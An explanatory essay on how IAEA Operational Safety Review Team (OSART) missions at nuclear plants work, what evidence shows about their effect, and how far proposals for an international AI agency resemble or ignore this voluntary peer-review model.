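# IAEA operational safety reviews (OSART) as a precedent for international oversight of AI

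## How an OSART mission works

An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission is an international review of operational safety at a nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that states do not divert it to weapons, sends a team of foreign specialists to the plant for two to three weeks. The team comes only at the host government's request, and the plant may decline its advice. The latest totals in the IAEA's brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, from May 2022, are 213 missions at 119 plants in 37 countries. How useful the programme is as a precedent for international oversight of artificial intelligence depends heavily on what the team may examine and what happens to its report.

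OSART is separate from safeguards, the IAEA's better-known work. Safeguards inspectors check that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, under legal agreements that oblige the state to admit them, so a dispute over access depends on what the government has signed. In June 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let inspectors in. Two days later Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that an agreement existed and that to comply with it the IAEA "will have to have access and inspect", as Kelly reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Grossi was referring to an interim accord between Iran and the United States, not an ordinary safeguards agreement, but he likewise argued that an existing agreement required access. Nobody can make that argument for an OSART mission. The OSART team that visited Iran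 in 2018 came because Iran had asked for it.

The safety reviews have their own basis in Article III of the IAEA's Statute. According to the front matter of the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), the article authorises the agency to adopt safety standards and to provide for their application. The standards generally do not bind states. An OSART team compares what it sees at a plant with the standards and tells the plant where the two differ.

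The agency set up the programme in 1982, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Equipment failed, but the operators also misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, so the accident drew attention to how plants were run as well as how they were engineered. Several new plants were starting up at the time. The first team went to Kori, in South Korea, in August 1983. In November 2026 another team completed a mission at the same site, at a 1-gigawatt reactor that has operated commercially since 2012, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). France has hosted by far the most missions, with 34 by 2022, compared with nine in the United States. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011, countries requested missions more often, and the IAEA put more weight on accident management and safety culture.

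### Before the team arrives

The member state sends a letter to the head of the IAEA's nuclear safety department 18 to 24 months before its preferred mission date. The agency appoints a team leader from its own staff, who travels to the plant with a colleague for a preparatory meeting of two to four days. The brochure puts this meeting about a year before the mission, while an IAEA leaflet of tips for hosts gives a range of 12 to 18 months.

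At the meeting the two sides agree on the scope. A standard review of a working plant covers ten areas, including leadership, training, maintenance, radiation protection and accident management. The host can add others, such as long-term operation if it wants to extend the plant's life, and can leave some out. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015) on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large Japanese plant, has a chemistry chapter marked only "Not reviewed".

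The plant then assesses itself against the IAEA standards. At least a month before the mission, it sends the team an information package on its organisation, operating practices, performance indicators and general design. It also names a counterpart for each review area, often a senior official, and a "host plant peer", who knows the plant well, acts as liaison and attends the team's own meetings.

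The host utility, plant or national regulator normally pays for the review and must formally confirm that it will. The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund can instead cover missions that member states propose and the agency's Board of Governors approves.

The IAEA recruits the reviewers after the preparatory meeting. The team leader and deputy are IAEA staff, and they are joined by up to 16 reviewers and up to three observers from plants that expect to host a mission. Teams tend to be smaller in practice. The brochure's overview of a typical mission lists two or three IAEA staff and 10 to 13 outside experts. Reviewers need at least ten years of nuclear work and five in a supervisory post. Most come from other nuclear plants and some from regulators or technical support organisations, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. The IAEA does not allow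 nationals of the host country on the team. The 2015 team in Japan had twelve members, each with 20 to 40 years in the industry. One covered emergency planning, another covered severe accidents, and three shared maintenance and technical support.

### On site

The team spends its first day on access formalities and training. On the second day, it holds an entrance meeting with senior managers and the national regulator, then tours the plant in groups. After that, the reviewers work separately, each with a counterpart, until the end of the second week. They read procedures and records, and they interview staff to follow up on questions from the documents and to judge whether people understand their duties. They generally spend more than half of the review time watching work in the field.

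The working day starts at eight. At four the reviewers write up their notes, and from five to six they meet to exchange facts and concerns. The team leader briefs the plant manager daily. The reviewers' plant counterparts check that each observation is correct and typical, which matters when a reviewer may be reading translated procedures. Each reviewer presents the findings for his or her area at the exit meeting, but the managers should have heard nearly all of them by then.

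The 2022 brochure gives the length of the main mission as three weeks, but its day-by-day schedule covers 18 days, from team training on a Monday to the exit meeting on a Thursday. Recent missions match that schedule. The IAEA (2022) described its visit to Saeul, also in South Korea, as an 18-day mission, and the team had 13 experts from 11 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA assesses operational safety at Korean APR-1400 units*. The dates for Novovoronezh in Russia, in the IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* for January 2025, also span 18 days, as do those for Nogent in France in the IAEA's calendar for May 2024. The Shin Kori 2 mission took 16 days, which probably reflects variation between missions rather than a new standard, since the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa mission of 2015 lasted only 15 days, from 29 June to 13 July. Some of the difference may also come from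 how days are counted. The calendar dates for a 2025 mission to San'ao in China cover 18 days, but the IAEA called it a 17-day mission.

### From observed facts to a recommendation

OSART teams issue three main kinds of finding. A recommendation is advice on what the plant should improve. It is based on IAEA standards or proven international practice, and is supposed to address the root cause of a problem. A suggestion is a milder proposal, mainly for making already good performance more effective. A good practice is something markedly better than the team has seen elsewhere, and it must be new, of proven benefit and replicable at other plants. Teams also use two lower, informal grades, "encouragement" and "good performance", for points that do not quite qualify as one of these findings.

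The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa report contains six recommendations, nine suggestions and nine detailed good practices. The plant belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), and all seven of its reactors had been shut down since March 2012 at the time of the visit. The mission covered units 6 and 7. One recommendation concerned "operating experience", the industry's term for learning from faults, near misses and accidents at a plant itself and elsewhere.

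The reviewer and his colleagues had collected a string of separate facts:

- Staff did not report near misses consistently.
- The station had not used the lessons of significant events at Kori, Forsmark in Sweden and Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States to check its own practices.
- Several corrective actions were overdue, some by more than six months.
- When staff ranked events by significance, they did not consider what might have happened, and they carried out full root-cause analyses almost only for events in the top grade.
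- Operations, fire protection and other departments kept local reporting systems of their own, in which nobody screened the entries or looked for trends.

OSART reviewers group similar facts and then write an "issue" that accounts for them. Here the issue was that the station had no integrated system for managing operating experience, and that parts of its programme were incomplete. To explain why this mattered, the team added that the gaps might make the programme less effective at preventing events.

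The team then had to base the finding on the IAEA's standards. It cited SSR-2/2, the safety requirements for commissioning and operating nuclear plants, whose paragraphs match the facts fairly closely. Paragraph 5.27 requires an operator to have a systematic programme for handling operating experience and to draw lessons from other installations. Paragraph 5.28 covers investigating events according to their actual or potential significance, paragraph 5.30 covers timely corrective action, and paragraph 5.31 covers reporting near misses. The team also cited a safety guide on feedback from events.

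The team recommended that the station "should implement an integrated system to manage all operating experience" and fully develop reporting, screening, analysis, corrective action, trending and reviews of effectiveness. The recommendation used "should" where the standard used "shall". The team did not tell Tepco to clear the overdue actions or study the Forsmark event, because those lapses were symptoms. It also did not specify the new system.

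Many findings are more mundane. The same report made another recommendation because workers at height had not clipped on their harnesses, staff had ignored a rule about holding handrails, and glove use was inconsistent. The 2026 mission to Shin Kori 2 also raised industrial safety, along with arrangements to stop radioactive contamination from spreading, a topic on which an earlier mission in Japan had made a suggestion. The good practices at Shin Kori 2 included a virtual system in which control-room and field operators train together, a mechanical process for handling used carbon filters, and a monitoring system that combines real-time data on external hazards with plant-specific warnings.

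### The report and the return visit

On the last day, the team leader gives the plant manager a copy of the technical notes, which are the reviewers' detailed working record and remain restricted. The leader then writes the official report. The plant and the national regulator may comment on the draft before the IAEA sends the final version to the government that requested the mission.

At first only the IAEA, the utility and the regulator receive the report. The restriction lapses after 90 days unless the host country asks to keep it. According to the cover sheet of the Japanese report, the 90 days began on the date of the IAEA's transmittal letter, and a "contrary response" from the government of Japan would have stopped the release. Publication is therefore the default, but any government can prevent it without having to give a reason. The IAEA is due to deliver the Shin Kori 2 report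 within three months of the mission, so with the further 90 days it may not be public until about May 2027.

Many plants post the full text of their OSART reports on their websites, as Tepco did. The IAEA publishes the main conclusions of released reports on its site. It also keeps a database of results going back to 1991, which it shares on request with organisations and individuals in the nuclear industry.

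About 18 months after the mission, three to five people return for a week. These follow-up visits have been standard since 1989, and the IAEA had made 156 of them by May 2022. The plant first writes its own account of how it has responded to each recommendation and suggestion. The visitors then interview staff, read documents and observe the plant before giving each item one of three ratings: resolved, satisfactory progress or insufficient progress. An item counts as resolved only if the plant has dealt with the root cause, not just corrected the examples in the original report. The IAEA reports that plants do well on these ratings. The ratings go into an amended version of the report, which follows the same publication rule.

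### Limits of scope

The IAEA's foreword to the 2015 report warns that a mission is not a regulatory inspection. The team expects the plant to meet its country's requirements already and does not test compliance with national law. Nor does it assess the plant's overall safety or rank it against other plants. The findings are a "snapshot in time", and acting on them is "entirely discretionary". The report has no text on areas where the team had nothing to add, so a reader cannot tell how closely the team examined them. Security is also outside the scope, although a reviewer who notices a security problem may tell the plant manager.

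The IAEA regards sound design and construction as prerequisites for safe operation, and its teams concentrate on management, procedures and people rather than physical design. But the experts at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa also looked at what Tepco had built since Fukushima. They praised new backup power supplies and a sea wall designed to stand 15 metres above sea level, against an estimated tsunami height of 8.5 metres.

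The team was more cautious about Tepco's risk calculations. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often various faults would end in damage to the reactor core. The team observed that some of the fault frequencies the station started from were a hundred times lower than the values used internationally, and that the station appeared to assume much more reliable human performance than the IAEA standards recommend. Errors of that size could make a plant look far safer than it is. But the team had not reviewed the assessment in detail, and it only encouraged the station to follow recognised methods, which is the mildest comment a team can make, weaker than a suggestion.

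### Pre-operational and corporate missions

The IAEA offers two variants of the standard mission. One, the pre-operational mission or Pre-OSART, takes place while a new plant is being commissioned, ideally three to six months before operators first load fuel. By then the plant should have procedures in place, trained staff and some systems running, so that the team can judge whether the organisation is ready to start the reactor. The 2025 mission to San'ao was a Pre-OSART. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, also runs pre-startup reviews.

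Corporate missions date from 2013. A plant owner's head office makes many decisions that affect the plant's safety, and a team confined to the plant cannot fully examine them. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa team faced this limit when it found that Tepco had no guaranteed access to some of the original supplier's design documents. The corporate office was responsible for major modifications, so the team addressed its suggestion to both that office and the station. A corporate mission goes to the headquarters and can cover up to 15 areas, including procurement, staffing, communications and the company's internal oversight of safety. Its scope expressly excludes plant design. The review may also include contractors whose work the head office supervises.

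The reviewers on a corporate mission are people such as plant managers, heads of corporate oversight and senior executives, some of them recently retired. The IAEA excludes anyone with a possible conflict of interest. The host can also submit problems it found in its self-assessment. For each of these "self-identified issues", it supplies the supporting facts, the relevant IAEA standard and an action plan, and proposes whether to classify the issue as a recommendation or a suggestion. The team examines the issue and the plan during the mission, and the team and the host must then agree on the issue's status.

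## What the nuclear record shows

The IAEA's main evidence that OSART works comes from its follow-up visits. According to the IAEA's brochure, by the time of the 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 97% of the original findings. The IAEA has also published a figure of over 95% for 35 visits between 2012 and 2018. The periods overlap, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first.

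Plants that invite a team back evidently act on most of its advice, even though the programme has no power to enforce it. The head of Cernavoda in Romania said his staff had sometimes gone beyond the recommendations, and the operator of Pickering in Canada attributed part of the plant's improvement to its 2016 mission.

But the percentages combine "resolved" with "satisfactory progress", so a plant that had fully resolved none of its findings could still score 100%. They also weight all findings equally, so a plant gets as much credit for making its workers clip on their harnesses as for rebuilding its system for learning from accidents. And the IAEA is grading its own programme, because two of the four or five people on a typical follow-up team are agency staff.

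Plants choose to take part, and those that ask for criticism are probably readier than others to act on it. Some would have fixed the same problems anyway, especially problems they had found in their self-assessments. The follow-up visit is also voluntary. By May 2022 there had been about a quarter fewer follow-ups than missions. Some of the missing visits were not due yet, but Kazakhstan hosted a mission in 1998 and never had a follow-up. The percentages exclude plants that had no follow-up.

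Neither analysis compares accident rates at plants that have hosted missions with rates at plants that have not. The worst accidents are so rare that this comparison would be difficult for them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) put the historical rate at about one major release of radiation per 7,500 years of reactor operation. The world's roughly 440 reactors together take about 17 years to accumulate that much operating time, so even a large benefit from OSART could take decades to show up. Unplanned shutdowns and minor incidents are more common and would allow a quicker test, but the IAEA's published success rates do not use them.

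### Who invites a mission

By May 2022, France had hosted 34 missions, the United States nine and India only one. These differences do not match the number of reactors in each country. In 1991 the United States had 111 reactors in operation and France had 55, according to *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Britain had 37 and India seven. Britain has hosted only five missions since the programme began, while Ukraine has hosted 14, China 13 and Russia 12. The more recent missions to Novovoronezh, San'ao and Shin Kori 2 went to countries that had each hosted at least six before.

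A country's plants may be safe even if it has hosted few OSART missions. American operators have had their own peer reviews through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since 1979, and may see less need for the IAEA's. But the programme's coverage depends on who wants advice, and the agency has called in particular on states that have not hosted a mission recently to host one.

The host also chooses which reactor is reviewed. When GAO examined the programme in 1991, OSART teams had reviewed 61 of the world's 412 operating reactors, or about 15%, and had never visited seven of the countries with nuclear plants. They had reviewed 21% of Soviet-designed reactors, whose older models worried foreign governments most. So voluntary reviews reached some of the plants that needed them, but missed most of them.

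### Whether peer pressure is enough

A host can ignore an OSART team, so the team has to rely on persuasion and the host's concern for its own reputation. In a 1997 law review article, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, Washington asked whether such influence could bring states into line with international standards. She argued that peer review works by defining a group of equals and then increasing the penalty for departing from the group's norms. A scientist who presents poor data to colleagues may lose their respect, and with it grants and promotions. She thought nuclear operators and governments would respond to similar pressure, particularly if the public could see the results.

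Washington argued that governments would not accept an international regulator, but she concluded that collegial review could gradually draw them towards common standards without one. Foreign engineers could raise a problem with a plant's staff as a technical matter, whereas a complaint from a foreign government might have started a political dispute.

She also reported an earlier suggestion by Jack Barkenbus that states ignored many recommendations because they wanted a clean bill of health more than advice. He wanted the IAEA to start a review only if the state agreed to a return visit. Publicity was another possible remedy, but Washington saw that it might lead a plant with a poor record to stop asking for reviews instead of acting on its recommendations.

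Reviewers may also be too lenient, because they sympathise with their colleagues' difficulties or hope for gentle treatment when their own turn comes. Washington raised this problem in discussing the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996 under which governments review one another's reports on how they meet its general obligations. It could equally affect OSART, where the pool of qualified experts was so small that most of them knew, or knew of, one another, and no state had ever refused a nominee.

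The later follow-up figures are evidence against Barkenbus's complaint, at least for plants that accept a return visit. They don't resolve the worry about leniency, because a lenient team would make recommendations that were easy to carry out, and the plant would score well by following them. Washington bases her case on how the institutions work and what officials said about them, and she did not measure whether reviewed plants became safer.

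### Kozloduy, 1991

In June 1991 IAEA experts reviewed four reactors at Kozloduy, a plant on the Danube in Bulgaria, and found them in such poor condition that the agency advised against running them. The review was part of a special project on the WWER-440/230, an early Soviet reactor design, and not an OSART mission. The agency had proposed the project after countries operating these reactors asked for help. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1991), the project was to send teams of about 15 experts on three-week visits, and it drew on the agency's OSART experience as much as possible. But its teams examined the design of the reactors as well as their operation.

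The team found serious deficiencies at all four units. Equipment important for safety was in poor condition, operators had too little training, emergency procedures were inadequate and there were serious fire hazards. The IAEA said it would be "imprudent" to continue operating the units. Bulgaria's government accepted the team's conclusions but objected that the four units supplied about 25% of the country's electricity and that closing them all immediately would have severe economic and social consequences.

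The compromise was to stagger the shutdowns. Units 3 and 4 were already offline for scheduled work, and Bulgaria agreed to shut units 1 and 2 for repairs once the other two had restarted. Bulgaria kept roughly to this plan. Unit 4 restarted in August and unit 3 in November, while unit 1 shut down in September and unit 2 in November, according to INSP's *Kozloduy Operating History*, an account from a US-run programme on the safety of Soviet-designed reactors. The country therefore never had all four units offline at once.

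The review also helped bring in money. In July the IAEA's director general called a meeting of Bulgaria, seven other governments, the European Commission, the World Bank and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Further talks at the Commission produced an action plan based on a WANO proposal. The Commission was to finance and supervise the plan, which included urgent "housekeeping", a partnership with the French plant at Bugey and support for Bulgaria's regulator. The European Communities set aside 11.5 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro, for emergency safety work.

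In January 1993 Bulgarian officials reported that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development would provide another 24 million ECU. The grant required Bulgaria to close units 1 to 4 as early as possible. The government expected to close the first two by about 1997 and said the others could follow in 1998 if it had enough money to upgrade the replacement capacity.

Bulgaria missed both dates. It closed units 1 and 2 on 31 December 2002, under commitments it had made to the European Commission while preparing to join the European Union. The Commission also required it to close units 3 and 4 in 2006. *Kozloduy*, an article in Nuclear Engineering International that takes the plant's side, objected that there was no longer a technical reason to close them. The plant had carried out over 900 modifications between 1991 and 1996, at a cost of $145 million, and hundreds more in later programmes.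 In 2002 an IAEA mission concluded that safety at units 3 and 4 had reached the level of upgraded plants of similar age elsewhere. The Bulgarian regulator licensed the two units in 2003 for another eight and ten years.

The 1991 review documented the faults and prompted temporary shutdowns and repairs, although foreign money also supported the repairs. It contributed much less to the permanent closures. The development bank could attach conditions to a grant, and the Commission could attach them to EU membership. The Commission held to its demand on units 3 and 4 even after the IAEA's own experts had judged the safety problems resolved.

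### Japan before the Fukushima accident

Japan hosted six OSART missions between 1988 and 2015, the last at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The IAEA's published table lists missions by country, not by plant, so it does not show whether Fukushima Daiichi ever hosted one.

Tsunami protection was largely a matter for other kinds of review. None of the 14 areas that an OSART mission can now cover deals with the choice of site or the size of the wave a plant must withstand. Governments met in Vienna in June 2011, three months after the accident. The IAEA's *Chairpersons' Summaries* (2011) of the meeting listed "site/design reviews" as a separate task alongside OSART missions, and recorded a suggestion that the agency develop a new service to assess safety margins against earthquakes, tsunamis and floods.

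Tepco had assumed a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, but the wave that arrived was about 13 metres high, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Japanese regulator had not reviewed the company's estimate. An OSART team could have examined emergency planning at the plant, but the standard review did not include checking the tsunami calculation.

### Why reviews stayed voluntary

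The IAEA once had rules for safety inspections. A 1960 document allowed it to require safety reports from states whose nuclear projects it assisted, and to send inspectors in certain circumstances. Washington found that the agency concluded a few agreements on these terms but never made an uninvited safety inspection. When it revised the document in 1976, it replaced "inspections" with "safety missions", which generally required an invitation. The new text still provided for missions on the agency's own initiative, but none had taken place by 1997.

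Washington gave several reasons for this reluctance. Governments had long treated the diversion of nuclear material as an international problem and reactor safety as a domestic one, until the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed many minds. Most states had joined a treaty that required safeguards, but no equivalent treaty existed for safety. The IAEA feared that it would be morally or even legally responsible if a plant under its supervision had an accident. It was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and strict safety measures could make a plant much more expensive. Some critics of international rules worried instead that states would agree only on the lowest common standard and so weaken stricter national regulators.

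By 1991 some states wanted to make the IAEA's safety standards mandatory. GAO reported that the United States opposed this as an infringement of national sovereignty. GAO urged the State Department to reconsider. It also wanted the department to propose that the IAEA carry out more OSART missions, have more say over which reactors it reviewed and routinely check whether plants had followed its recommendations.

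The Fukushima accident revived the argument. At the June 2011 meeting, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, suggested that national authorities review the safety of every plant and that the agency then give a second opinion. World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era* reported that the agency's reviews could be random and cover the whole industry over a few years. Delegates discussed making OSART missions mandatory, and some suggested starting with older plants. The IAEA's summaries described a quick review of all 440 reactors as "not realistic" and proposed a target of one plant in ten over three years.

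The IAEA dropped or weakened most of these proposals over the summer. It first dropped the 10% target and the random selection, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). Its next draft still had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" and host at least one OSART mission within three years. The 29 August version "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews "voluntarily", and added "voluntarily" to the OSART provision as well.

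Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China had stressed the primary role of national authorities, while France, an exporter of nuclear plants, wanted stricter international action. One Western diplomat thought governments were losing interest as memories of the accident faded. The board approved the plan by consensus on 13 September. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued that countries should first complete their national assessments, act on the results and use existing programmes, according to AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011). Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many members had wanted in June, and Germany and France were reportedly unhappy too. Much of this account comes from anonymous diplomats, and neither news report explains in detail why India, Pakistan and China objected.

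The target would have been demanding but probably not impossible. Ten per cent of 440 is 44 reactors, or about 15 a year for three years, and the IAEA later gave its normal rate as six to eight missions a year. But one mission can cover several reactors. If each covered two, as at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2015, the agency would have needed 22 missions, or about seven a year. A random draw would not have paired reactors so conveniently, and the agency would also have had to keep up the missions that states requested. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) had found that the IAEA was unable to carry out all of its additional safety work and operational reviews. But after Chernobyl the agency had managed at least one OSART mission a month, according to Washington, and "some reinforcement" of its capabilities would have been enough, according to the June 2011 summaries. The objections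 that diplomats described were about national control, not a shortage of reviewers.

### The industry's compulsory reviews

WANO, which nuclear operators founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, requires its members to host peer reviews. It can do this because companies accept the reviews as part of their membership, so no government has to give an outside body authority over its plants. Unlike the IAEA, which normally releases OSART reports, WANO keeps its reports confidential, so the public cannot check what the reviewers found or whether the plant responded.

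Confidentiality may encourage operators to be more open with their reviewers, but it also makes WANO's results harder to assess than the IAEA's. Membership did not guarantee full cooperation. In June 2011 WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said that the organisation would define what it expected of members and follow up on those that were "not fully participating", as World Nuclear News reported. By then WANO had asked every nuclear operator in the world to check whether its plants could cope with a loss of power or with a fire or flood worse than they were designed for. It received answers for every plant except Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour Fukushima Daini. About a third of the reactors needed revised procedures, and over a tenth needed improvements in the availability of equipment.

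## Which parts of the IAEA the AI proposals copy

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's safeguards inspectors, not its safety reviewers. The IAEA does at least five things that an AI body could copy. It verifies that states keep their non-proliferation commitments, writes safety standards, reviews plants by invitation, coordinates information in emergencies and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Most proposals combine several of these, usually with verification at the centre, but they almost entirely leave out invited reviews.

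### OpenAI's call, then and now

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far more capable than people. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. A developer could not refuse a review or ignore a bad result. The proposal suggested that companies first follow such rules voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them, before any international agency existed.

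The same post also suggested that the leading developers agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Altman and Brockman's current proposal, published in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, is closer to that idea. It calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew.

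António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Altman separately suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The commission regulates American nuclear plants directly, which neither the IAEA's safeguards inspectors nor its OSART teams do. Many nuclear specialists were sceptical, and an essay from the think tank CIRSD listed several who advised against modelling AI governance closely on nuclear governance.

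### Verification

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed plan. Its proposed International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. The agency could then monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what the chips are computing. Eventually, inspectors might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering.

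States could refuse to admit these inspectors, but under a companion treaty, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could not easily stockpile chips in advance, because new generations make them obsolete within a few years. Belfield takes this arrangement from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. He thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China.

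Belfield writes that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of power plants to ensure compliance with "agreed-upon safeguards". This conflates two programmes with different legal foundations, because safeguards are compulsory but a plant is free to reject everything an OSART team recommends. The AI agency he proposes would make safety oversight compulsory too. The IAEA has no such power over safety, and governments declined to move towards it in 2011, when they kept OSART missions voluntary.

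*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines another verification regime, which would certify how much computing power was used to train a model, what kind of model it was, and whether the pre-release safety evaluations were done. The certificate would not cover how the developer's managers responded to the evaluations, which is the sort of question an OSART team asks.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether AI needs an IAEA. She breaks safeguards down into 24 tools and asks which of them could work for AI, discussing three in detail:

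- **A public database.** The IAEA's version gathers news, research papers and company announcements, which analysts then check. An independent group could build one for AI without permission from any government or company.
- **Voluntary reporting.** Developers would disclose more about incidents, outside audits and attempts to make their models misbehave. This depends on the companies' cooperation, which Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could encourage.
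- **Hardware inventories.** Developers or data-centre operators would give a central authority a confidential list of their equipment. Krawec considers this the least feasible of the three, because it needs an authority with the power to demand the list.

None of these tools carries a penalty of its own, and somebody else would have to act on the information they produce. Voluntary reporting and OSART both require consent, but a company that reports on itself chooses what to disclose, while a plant that hosts an OSART mission lets outsiders look for problems its managers may not have noticed.

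### Standards, emergencies and peaceful use

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) covers a wider range of functions, including safety standards, inspections, information-sharing and emergency response. The IAEA runs an Incident and Emergency Centre that shares information in a nuclear crisis, and countries can ask the agency for help. Wasil suggests that an AI counterpart could maintain crisis communication channels and make sure that developers have emergency plans.

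His main interest is still verification. He proposes an agreement that would allow only a joint international laboratory to carry out certain kinds of advanced AI research, while inspectors looked for unauthorised projects elsewhere. Countries would have to consent to the agreement and could later withdraw. If the inspectors found a violation, the agency would depend on governments to respond. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies by Wasil and colleagues, describes the same dependence at the IAEA, whose board can refer a state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

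*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) starts from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulation, the part of the agency's work that includes OSART. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review, places Cha among scholars who see useful functions in the IAEA but think it inappropriate to copy the institution directly. One reason is that software spreads and changes in ways that nuclear material does not. Another is that private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years.

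Other proposals emphasise the IAEA's role in promoting peaceful uses of a technology. RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, suggested a UN body for the peaceful uses of AI. Belfield would give his agency a similar mandate, including help with skills and computing infrastructure. Such help could persuade countries that have no leading AI companies to join, but it would not by itself reveal anything about how safely a company operates.

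### How close the proposals come to OSART

The nearest match is the "conditional AI safety treaty" of Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would test these models during development, with access to at least some of their inner workings. Audits of the developer's security and governance, including its safety culture, would be compulsory, and accredited private firms could carry them out. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined.

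The proposed audit of safety culture borrows from the IAEA's safety work. Scholefield and colleagues describe agency visits to nuclear facilities to read procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to safety, their understanding of risks, and how the organisation communicates and allocates resources. OSART reviewers use similar methods, but Scholefield and colleagues do not name OSART or discuss reviews by invitation. They also argue that audits would at least increase transparency and so put pressure on developers to prioritise safety. This resembles Washington's case for peer review in the nuclear industry. Such pressure could work without a power to pause development, as long as outsiders could see the results.

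None of the five inspection texts mentions OSART in the passages that set out its scheme. These passages are OpenAI's 2023 post, Wasil's article, the treaty paper, Belfield's account of his agency and Krawec's main discussion. They also don't discuss a review that the host requests and may then ignore. Hatz's survey of 43 works that draw on nuclear history doesn't mention OSART either, although some of those works may.

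The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, mentions peer review in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). A footnote to the paper's account of the IAEA credits the Convention on Nuclear Safety with improving safety through peer reviews, but those reviews examine governments' reports rather than plants. The main text praises the IAEA's "rigorous inspections" under the heading of nuclear safety, but the supporting footnote cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These proposals therefore do not reflect a considered rejection of OSART. Most were meant to provide a way to check compliance, which was never OSART's purpose.

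### The objections to an IAEA for AI

Belfield identifies three main criticisms of the IAEA model: governments do not agree on the risk, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed in the past. The critics had a verification agency in mind, and their arguments are not equally strong against an OSART-style body, which would not verify material or need the power to compel.

The first criticism is that governments founded the IAEA after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI could cause a comparable disaster. Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of each new generation of models will provide better evidence. But better evidence does not guarantee political agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking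 AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails while American and Chinese officials discussed them.

An OSART-style body could begin without a shared view of catastrophic risk, because a host needs only to want advice. The United States, for example, has hosted nine missions even though it opposed mandatory nuclear safety standards in 1991. Reviewers would still need a standard to judge a company against, as OSART teams have the IAEA's. AI standards are less settled, and Scholefield and colleagues describe work on them as still under way. Reviewers could hold a company to its own published safety policy, but the company would then have set the standard it is judged by.

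Belfield concedes that a trained model is intangible, since it is only software, but points out that training one requires enormous physical resources. He calculated that, if past trends continued, a leading training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 and about five gigawatts of electricity, which inspectors could hardly miss. They would have more difficulty judging what the model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to measure. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms weakened the link between the two.

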